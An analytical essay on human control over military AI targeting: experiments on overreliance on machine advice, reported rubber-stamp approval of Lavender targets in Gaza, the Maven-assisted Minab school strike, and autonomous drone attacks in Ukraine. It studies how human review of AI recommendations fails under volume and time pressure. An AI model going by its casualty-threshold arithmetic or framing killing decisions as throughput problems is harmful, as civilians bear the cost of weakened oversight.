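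The cadets worked with three levels of help. At the lowest, the screen only marked the danger zone around the enemy. The next level added a scale showing the risk to allies. At the highest, the screen recommended whether to attack, based on which choice would lead to fewer allied deaths on average. As the help increased, the cadets' sense of responsibility fell from 84 to 72 to 59 on a scale from −100 to 100. But how often they attacked did not change significantly, and they chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94%, 93% and 96% of trials, respectively.

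The cadets felt much less responsible while making nearly the same decisions. Their sense of agency, measured by the same keypress-and-tone method as in the shock experiments, didn't change either. Like the beetle experiment, this is a reason to doubt that operators' feelings of responsibility control what they do. The cadets may also have had little need for the machine, since they could do the sums themselves. The recommendation was always right by its own measure, so they had no errors to catch.

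When people feel less responsible for a decision, they may be shifting some of the responsibility to the machine. Participants in *Don't blame me* held the AI about as responsible as its developer, though most philosophers would say that only the developer can be morally responsible. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment that compared phrases such as "Dr. AI advised" with wording that presented the AI as a tool. The wording changed whom people held responsible for harm, especially among people with little experience of such systems. An armed force that wants its officers to take responsibility for their decisions should probably not give its targeting software a name and a personality.

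### Four seconds or fifteen

The Belgian team then added time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). They gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on a simulated drone strike, with and without an AI recommendation. In the hard cases, killing a group of enemies risked harming civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

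Participants felt slightly less responsible when the AI gave advice (69, down from 75) and when time was short (71, down from 73), again on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers report no effect of either the AI or the time limit on how often people attacked. They had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but they don't report how often anyone followed its advice, so we can't tell from the lower ratings whether this happened.

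Two earlier experiments that Salatino and colleagues summarise are more informative about errors, though neither involved killing. In one, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. They performed worse with the shorter limit, with or without a machine's help, and they accepted many of its wrong recommendations. In the other, people had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they detected fewer of the machine's errors with the shorter limit. This suggests that a minimum review time would help reviewers catch some mistakes, at least when they have something to examine.

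### What it takes to catch an error

People seem to catch a machine's errors best when they have evidence of their own. West Point cadets who could still see the aircraft's distinguishing features seldom followed wrong advice, while Holbrook's students, who could no longer see the mark, followed random advice more often than not. The comparison is rough, since the tasks, advisers and participants all differed. But Horowitz and Kahn also found, within a single experiment, that people changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify. This is a reason for commanders to give whoever approves a strike a source of information that doesn't pass through the targeting system.

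People also need to know how often the machine is wrong, and a test overseer could help to tell them. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. The cadets were trusting an assurance, and the same assurance from a careless overseer would have made a bad adviser more persuasive. It would be more useful to tell them how often the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, and under what conditions.

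Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants had already taken as long as they wanted to commit to an answer before the robot gave its advice. Deliberating first may help people who can still consider the evidence, but it can't restore evidence they no longer have.

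None of this research tested experienced operators in combat. The participants were students, cadets, junior officers and members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Professionals may know their equipment better, but they may also have learned to rely on it. The advisers were also far weaker than the AI of 2026. Most were scripts that gave right or wrong answers as the experimenters had planned, and none could examine new evidence or answer an objection. A student who doubts a robot that guesses is in a different position from an officer who doubts an AI system like Maven. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used Maven in the war against Iran to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

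Suppose a person identifies 72% of targets correctly, as Holbrook's students did, a machine identifies 95%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions they would disagree about 302 times, and the machine would be right in 266 of those cases. A person who always insisted on their own answer would make 280 errors, while one who always deferred to the machine would make 50. Human approval could catch only the 36 of those 50 machine errors where the person was right. In the other 14, both would be wrong, so there would be no disagreement to reveal the error.

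So telling people to trust machines less would be bad advice if the machine is good. They need to recognise the 36 cases among the 302, which is much harder than being generally sceptical, and an approver who sees only the machine's output has almost no way to do it. The task also gets harder as the machine improves, because its errors become rarer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people miss more errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

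## Target lists in Gaza: human approval at high volume

Holbrook's students judged 12 targets each, whereas Israeli intelligence officers reportedly approved dozens of people a day as targets during the war in Gaza, from a list that software had helped to compile. The war began after Hamas killed some 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages on 7 October 2023. These officers could in principle have taken much longer over each decision than a Patriot crew, which has to react to an incoming missile.

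### Proposing a target and attacking it

The Israeli military's targeting tools only propose targets, so they are not autonomous weapons. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, classifies them as decision-support systems, which help analysts and commanders gather and analyse information. The air force then carries out most of the strikes.

Such a system still tests human control, because the person who approves targets is most of what separates it from an autonomous weapon. If an officer approves every name without looking at any evidence, the same people die as if no approval were required. However, people can check a list hours or days before an attack, which is an advantage over a weapon that picks its own targets.

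The Israeli military uses at least two tools that suggest targets. Habsora (Hebrew for "the gospel") suggests buildings and other physical objects, while Lavender suggests people. According to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research group, Habsora produced up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year.

### What the officers said

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. It is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

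By their account, as summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes the magazine's claim that the army tolerated a misidentification rate of about 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

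The army reportedly gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list early in the war. According to the passage quoted in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the machine had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. In TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, the officer describes having "zero added-value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. Officers also said that commanders kept demanding more targets.

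Checking whether the target is male can reveal that the system has marked a woman, but not that it has wrongly linked a man to Hamas. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officer had causal power, since he or she could reject a name, but almost no epistemic access.

### The military's answer

The Israeli military says it is "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully (IDF, 2024). It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about operatives, and says nobody may treat a person as a target merely for appearing in it. It says an analyst must assess the intelligence and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that particular attack.

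Part of the military's account contradicts the officers outright. In a statement recorded in the AI Incident Database, the military denied in April 2024 that it used any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, whereas the officers described a score from 1 to 100. But much of the military's account concerns what its rules require, while the officers were describing what people did. An approval after 20 seconds is still a human approval, but it is hardly the independent examination that the rules demand. The IDF's account contains no figures for how long analysts spend on a name, how many names they reject, or how often the tools are wrong.

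Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, have defended the process by arguing that the tools are only a very preliminary part of it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports their claim that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse the recommendations afterwards in a "target room". If so, the officer with 20 seconds was only one of several reviewers. How much the later reviews helped depends on whether anyone checked again that the man was a Hamas operative. A lawyer asked whether an attack on him is proportionate may simply assume that he is.

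### What later reporting added

The military acknowledges using both tools, and by 10 November 2023 it said that it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days. That is more than 400 a day, and more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014 (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

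In September 2026 Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 unnamed Israeli insiders. Its title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In the Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, the military says that nobody can verify the witnesses' identities and that only humans select and approve strikes. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its reporters and their partners had interviewed more than 100 sources over three years, including senior commanders who had helped to authorise strikes. According to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*, the Guardian also cited leaked classified documents and said that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Associated Press had since confirmed both the use of AI and the loosening of safeguards.

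The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* raises a more specific objection: the 24 witnesses talk about different subjects, so they can't all be counted as confirming any one claim. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the 20-second figure, which is one officer's description of a personal routine. Without the approval logs, nobody outside the military can tell how typical that routine was.

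The evidence that the rules were loosened is firmer. In October 2026 Yaniv Kubovich of the Israeli daily Haaretz published testimony from former intelligence personnel, which Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises. One of them recalled reservists with no intelligence background joining the targeting directorate to look for the most junior targets, and said that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook was marked. A person can apply that criterion without AI, and it probably produces many errors.

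### A thousand names

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the time allowed. Reviewing 1,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 5.6 hours, less than one working day for one person. At ten minutes each it takes about 167 hours, or 21 working days. If a tenth of the names are wrong, the number of wrongful approvals depends on how many of those errors the reviewers catch:

| Errors caught | Wrongful approvals, list of 1,000 | Wrongful approvals, list of 37,000 |
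|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 3,330 |
| 50% | 50 | 1,850 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |

Nobody has published data on what share of errors reviewers catch in this task, so the link between review time and errors caught is a guess. If spending ten minutes on each name instead of 20 seconds raised that share from 10% to 90%, the extra 161 hours would keep 80 people off the approved list, or about two hours of an analyst's time for each person. A hundred analysts could give all 37,000 names ten minutes each in about eight working days.

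But ten minutes may be far too little. Establishing that someone belongs to an armed group can mean reading intercepted messages and comparing several sources, and people working without the software had found only about 50 targets a year. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* observes that having several people cross-check each target would lose at least some of the speed gained from the software. Careful reviewers would also mistakenly reject some real militants as targets, and a commander who wants more targets is likely to notice those mistakes first.

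### What a commander settles beforehand

About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the Israeli cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. According to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, which Ben Daniel cites, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi said that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu answered that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. If the account is accurate, the need for approval was limiting the bombing at that point, and Netanyahu treated it as an obstacle.

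Ben Daniel argues that AI removed the obstacle and that killing on this scale would have been impossible without it. The second claim is hard to establish, because air forces destroyed whole cities in the 1940s without targeting software, and untrained staff with looser criteria can also lengthen a list. More plausibly, the software made it easier to bomb on this scale while still recording a separate approval for each target.

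Demand for more targets can also make the list less accurate. Suppose that 10% of the 1,000 highest-scoring names are wrong, and that a commander who wants more targets has analysts add the next 1,000, of which 30% are wrong. The list now contains 400 errors instead of 100. Reviewers who catch half the errors would wrongly approve 200 names instead of 50. To get back to 50, they would have to catch 87.5% of the errors, with half as much time for each name unless the commander also adds staff.

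The number of civilian deaths that commanders permit probably matters even more. SiliconANGLE (2024) relays testimony given to the Guardian that officers were allowed to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking target. The limit for attacks on senior commanders was reportedly over 100. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) explains that "twenty NAZA" means approval for up to 20 civilian deaths. One witness in the film mentions a limit of 500 for a single target, but nothing else in the film supports that figure.

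Reviewers who never made a mistake would remove all 100 wrong names and leave 900 real but junior militants. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would then permit up to 13,500. Actual strikes may have killed far fewer people than the limit allowed, but even an average of one civilian per strike would mean 900 civilian deaths, nine times the number of people the reviewers removed from the list.

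The military also reportedly bombed suspected operatives at home at night, when their families were with them, and used a system called "Where's Daddy?" to learn when they had returned. Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save expensive ones. A junior militant in a high-rise was therefore safe, while one in a small building could die along with everyone else in it. An officer checking the name had no influence over the time and place of the strike or the choice of bomb.

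Defenders of the military object that the film misrepresents these numbers. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* points out that the law requires armies to estimate civilian harm, and that commanders can use the estimate to change the weapon, warn residents or cancel the strike. Whether the estimate protects civilians depends on how many expected casualties a commander will accept before refusing a strike.

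The attack on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 shows that a high-level review may change little. The target was a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari. According to Kubovich's sources, the planners knew that he was in a tunnel under one of several large buildings but not which one, so they decided to bring down a group of occupied buildings. They referred the decision to the chief of staff with an estimate that roughly 100 people would be killed or injured, and he or his office approved it. One source later put the dead at around 250. The chief of staff had information, authority and at least some time, but a colleague recalled being told that Biari was killing soldiers at that moment. President Trump had called off the 2019 attack on Iran because of a comparable casualty estimate.

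In a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, the military said that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. This could be true of the average strike even if the total death toll is much higher. If better intelligence halves the deaths per strike but the number of strikes quadruples, twice as many people die, and an officer who approves one strike at a time cannot see that increase.

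### The school in Minab

The United States began its own campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

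On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Walls had separated the school from the base since at least 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

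Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some personnel at US Central Command expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

The officials also said that decisions higher up had weakened the review. The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory.

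Former military officials have blamed humans, not AI, because people had left the data out of date. People did cause the original error, but if staff assumed that the software would catch old data, their reliance on it also helped the error go uncorrected. This resembles the overreliance in the laboratory experiments, except that here people seem to have trusted the machine to do a check it was not performing.

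It remains unclear what any human reviewer examined. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but nobody has established whether it used an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not yet published its findings. Even if he is right, that person may have approved a record without checking it. United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".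 They saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check sources other than the database entry. Ten minutes spent on a record labeled "Revolutionary Guard" would have confirmed the mistake. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website. At ten minutes each, 21 people could have checked 1,000 targets against such sources in one working day, a small effort compared with the cost of the missiles.

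Another risk is that the machine adds a target that people had missed, as in an earlier American strike. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced civilian harm.

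Since Minab, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told reporters that it has already caught some inconsistencies. It could well have caught the school if someone had connected it to the 2019 note or to recent images. But some of Central Command's staff believed before the strike that Maven did this, and a function that usually works will give them a better reason not to check the intelligence themselves.

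## The autonomous drone test near Bakhmut in 2024: control that ends at launch

In a test that a Ukrainian drone maker made public in June 2026, ten drones reportedly flew to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and attacked whatever their software recognised there. Nobody approved any target, whereas the Israeli officers who approved targets in Gaza could at least see a name and reject it. People could control the drone attack only through what they decided beforehand.

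### What Kokhanovskyy described

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about the test at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary, dates it to about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched an assigned area in "Terminator" mode. The operators had no video and could not intervene. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

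This account comes only from Kokhanovskyy. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls his statements the only evidence that soldiers have died this way. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, reports that Kokhanovskyy was not present and that the unit remains unnamed. There is no video of the attack, and the government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step. Still, it would be odd for him to invent, at an embassy event, an attack that the Defence Ministry's rules would forbid. The story is probably true in outline, but its details are poorly supported.

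Two or three hits could account for a couple of soldiers and a truck, so it is unclear what the other drones did. They may have crashed, found nothing, struck the same truck, or hit something that the later flight missed. An inspection from the air can show that a soldier is dead, but not whether he had his hands up when he was hit.

### What Ukraine's rules require

According to Glavcom, the Defence Ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, so a person must identify and confirm the target. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control. But UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. GZERO Media's March 2025 interview *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes the requirement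 for a human in the loop as a shared view among the armed forces, with no legislation requiring it. It is therefore hard to tell whether the test broke a rule that existed in 2024, or who could have allowed an exception.

The rule may not last. Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with companies whether to loosen it. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July 2026, said Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

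The ministry has also described its position more loosely. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that, after a trial of drone guidance in September 2026, the ministry said a human makes the decision on use. That description would also fit the Bakhmut test, since a person decided to use those drones. In 2013, Article 36 objected that British promises of human control were too loose in the same way.

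### What people decided and what they gave up

| Matter | Who or what settled it near Bakhmut |
|---|---|
| Where to attack | People, who assigned the area |
| When to attack | People, about ten minutes before the search began |
| How much force to send | People, who chose ten small drones |
| What counts as a target | People, but very broadly: whatever the software recognised |
| Which soldier or vehicle to hit | The software |
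| Whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering | Nobody |
| Whether a civilian or a Ukrainian soldier had entered the area | Nobody, unless the software could tell them apart |
| Whether to call off an attack | Nobody |

The area can change during the ten-minute flight. In that time, someone on foot can cover about 800 metres, and a car at 60 km/h can cover ten kilometres. To be sure that no civilian would be in the area, an officer would have needed to check well beyond its edges. Toggweiler notes that it isn't clear whether the drones could even tell friend from foe.

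After launch, someone overseeing the test could not affect those ten drones or know what they were doing. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the overseer had no causal power and no epistemic access. The overseer could still warn nearby Ukrainian troops, wait, inspect the result and refuse to run another test.

The unit could have kept more control by planning the test differently. If it had sent one drone at a time and inspected the area after each, it would have had nine further chances to stop. Piloted drones evidently sent back pictures from the area afterwards, so a radio link seems to have been possible there, at least by then. If a link was also possible during the attack, someone could have watched and held a stop button, but the unit gave up that option to find out whether the drones worked without it.

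### Why armies want drones without a link

Jamming is the main military reason to do without a link between pilot and drone, because the pilot loses the drone when the signal is lost. Both armies already use software for the last part of the flight, but according to Meduza, machine vision is widely used only to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen.

In the September trial, a drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven companies managed this in at least two of three attempts and were recommended for procurement. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Such guidance helps only if the link lasts until the operator has seen a target. If jamming cuts the link sooner,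 the drone has to choose a target itself or fail. A drone that chooses its own target must also avoid the wrong ones, which the trial's pass mark did not measure.

Russia has the same problem. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia's V2U drone compares its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain because Ukrainian jamming disrupts satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

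The other reason is that drone operators are targets. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, after Russia's elite Rubicon unit began hunting them. Frontline units were at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. Fedorov wanted operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country. This would protect them, but they would still depend on a link that the enemy can jam, whereas a fully autonomous drone avoids both problems.

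Commanders also have selfish reasons to keep a person involved. The forces described in the GZERO interview did not let drones strike on their own because the drones made too many mistakes. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that the team behind one system has left automatic firing off for fear of hitting its own side. These reasons will weaken as recognition improves, and they protect a commander's own soldiers much better than they protect an enemy trying to surrender.

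### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that operators had sent the drone to the station, where it had picked its own target, probably propane tanks.

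The deaths are well established, and the evidence for autonomy is fairly good. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for a remote operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas alone would not prove that a drone chose its target, since it could have been following a programmed route. The code on an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer is stronger evidence, because according to the investigators it showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

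However, the investigators were all on the Ukrainian side. The reporters examined two other drones that had failed to explode, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed module was its product, but that doesn't establish what the module did. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that if the findings hold, the attack is the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

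Whether autonomous targeting caused the deaths is less clear. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building on the way to its target. A drone on a programmed route could have hit the same building, though a pilot with a working video link might have avoided it. Even if the drone had reached its target, it would have exploded among propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. People chose the petrol station and the kind of object to hit, and those choices put civilians in danger.

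### Wood's case for control before launch

Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends weapons that nobody can stop. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can keep both control and responsibility if they do enough beforehand. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Meaningful control doesn't require anyone to watch or intervene during an attack. Otherwise nobody could meaningfully control long-range artillery or a fire-and-forget missile, which needs no guidance from the person who launched it.
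2. People can narrow what a weapon might do before they launch it. They can limit its range, explosive load and running time, choose the place and hour, and set what it may attack.
3. If they act in good faith and know the weapon well enough to foresee reasonably what it will do, it extends their will, much as a thermostat carries out its owner's wishes about temperature.
4. They therefore remain responsible for the results, including the mistakes they knowingly risked.

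Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Only the policy loop has to include a human. For example, an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration may confuse tanks with bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites, send it at night when farmers are at home, or add a camera and require all the sensors to agree.

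Some engineers already build weapons this way. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn.

Wood argues only that a lack of live supervision isn't enough to condemn such weapons. The argument excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and Wood accepts that other legal and ethical rules may forbid a particular weapon or attack.

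### Open sea and the Bakhmut front

The argument works in an easier case than Bakhmut. Suppose a navy searches a stretch of open ocean, finds enemy warships and no civilian vessels, and launches weapons that look for the radar and engine signatures of those warships. The weapons switch themselves off after an hour. A merchant ship at 15 knots travels about 28 km in that time, so the navy also has to search a margin of that width around the area.

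The claim that control needs no live supervision is plausible at sea, where a captain whose missile flies for several minutes without guidance still seems to control it in an ordinary sense. But Wood's notion of control is very permissive. Wood writes that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. By that standard, the unit near Bakhmut probably had control as well. Kokhanovskyy's prediction that everything in the area would be dead was precise, and the drones may have carried out their users' will very well. Yet attacking everything in an area is a bad aim if some of the people there might be wounded or surrendering. Showing that a weapon is under control in Wood's sense therefore doesn't show that anyone should launch it.

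Wood also objects that requiring live control over each attack would ban missile defences that almost everyone accepts. That is true of a blanket requirement, but the ICRC's proposal avoids the problem by banning only autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest.

At sea, limits on place and time can provide most of the protection for civilians. If no civilian ships are within reach, it hardly matters how well the weapon can recognise one. On land, the protection these limits provide depends on how many civilians are in the area. Suppose a drone attacks 5% of the civilian vehicles it comes across. On a road with 40 of them, it would attack two on average (if it carried enough munitions). In an area with only one, the chance of attacking it would be one in twenty. If a drone attacks everything it sees, its software does not protect civilians, so the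 attack area must contain none. Most civilians had probably left such a heavily contested part of the front, but Kokhanovskyy does not describe any search to check that none remained.

No map can exclude wounded soldiers, because they are where the fighting is. The Cipher Brief reports that wounded Ukrainians wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation, so on any day a stretch of front may contain people it is unlawful to attack. In an attack by ten drones, the first may also wound a soldier whom the second then finds. Wood suggests uploading markings that the weapon must not strike, but a wounded infantryman usually has none. This is much less of a problem at sea, because an enemy warship remains a lawful target when sailors aboard are wounded. A weapon that identifies targets by engine noise would not detect a warship's surrender, but warships rarely surrender.

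Wood's requirement of competence is also easier to meet at sea. Navies can record the signatures of particular ships and measure how often a sensor confuses them. The drones near Bakhmut were still being tested, and armies test weapons because they don't yet know how they will behave. The unit may have practised on a range first, but nobody has published an error rate.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects more generally that nobody can fully predict or explain what many AI weapons will do. Wood would reply that nobody can predict where each fragment of a grenade will fly either. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a grenade's fragments scatter in a pattern that engineers have measured. A recognition error may depend on smoke, a blanket or an unusual coat, and a soldier who has never seen the software fail has no comparable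 pattern to rely on.

The last step, from control to responsibility, seems right in principle. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". But people who send a bomb to a petrol station can foresee victims without choosing them, so they are hardly blameless. Castellanos-Jankiewicz has a stronger case on prosecution, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and a court may not find it in someone who launched a drone and never learned what it detected.

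Holding anyone responsible also requires evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. The Bakhmut commander may be fully responsible, but the public doesn't know who that is or what orders they gave. A signed record of the area, the time, the permitted targets and the checks made before launch would take very little effort. It would show who is accountable for a wrongful death, though not always what the dead person was doing.

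Wood thinks that software which only recommends targets can threaten human control more than an autonomous weapon does, because people defer to it instead of using their own judgement. The officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name is an example. A careful commander who plans one autonomous attack at sea may well exercise more judgement than that officer did over hundreds of approvals. But this compares a careful planner with a careless approver. A hurried planner can reuse the previous day's map, and after launch nobody is in a position to notice if it is out of date.

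### Shells and landmines

The best defence of the Bakhmut test is that artillery could lawfully have shelled the same soldiers. A gun crew can't stop a shell it has fired, even if the soldiers raise a white flag. Shelling might also have killed more people, since a barrage can hit anyone near where the shells land.

The comparison fails partly because of time and aim. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, near a point that somebody chose. The drones flew for ten minutes and then searched for people, so a soldier who had crawled away from the fighting was safer from a shell than from them. The drones also carried cameras. A gunner several kilometres away cannot see a man raise his hands, but a pilot watching a drone's video can, and could turn the drone away. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera. In "Terminator" mode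 the camera could still capture such a gesture, but no person could act on it.

A landmine is a closer comparison, because people choose the place and the trigger and the victim arrives later. The drone is better in one way, since its battery runs out within the hour, while a mine can kill a farmer decades after the war. But people can fence off a minefield or walk around it, and a mine doesn't follow them.

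Wood's example is the anti-tank mine, which a person's weight normally won't set off. That example supports the case for autonomous weapons that attack tanks or warships. The Bakhmut drones attacked people as well as vehicles, so they are more like anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned by treaty because either a soldier or a child can set them off.

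## The Pentagon's testing and review rules: what a test overseer can establish

The unit near Bakhmut launched its drones before anyone had published how often the software chose a wrong target. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to settle that question before a weapon reaches a commander. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons across the US armed forces.

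### What the directive requires

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't specify the appropriate level, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the previous version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

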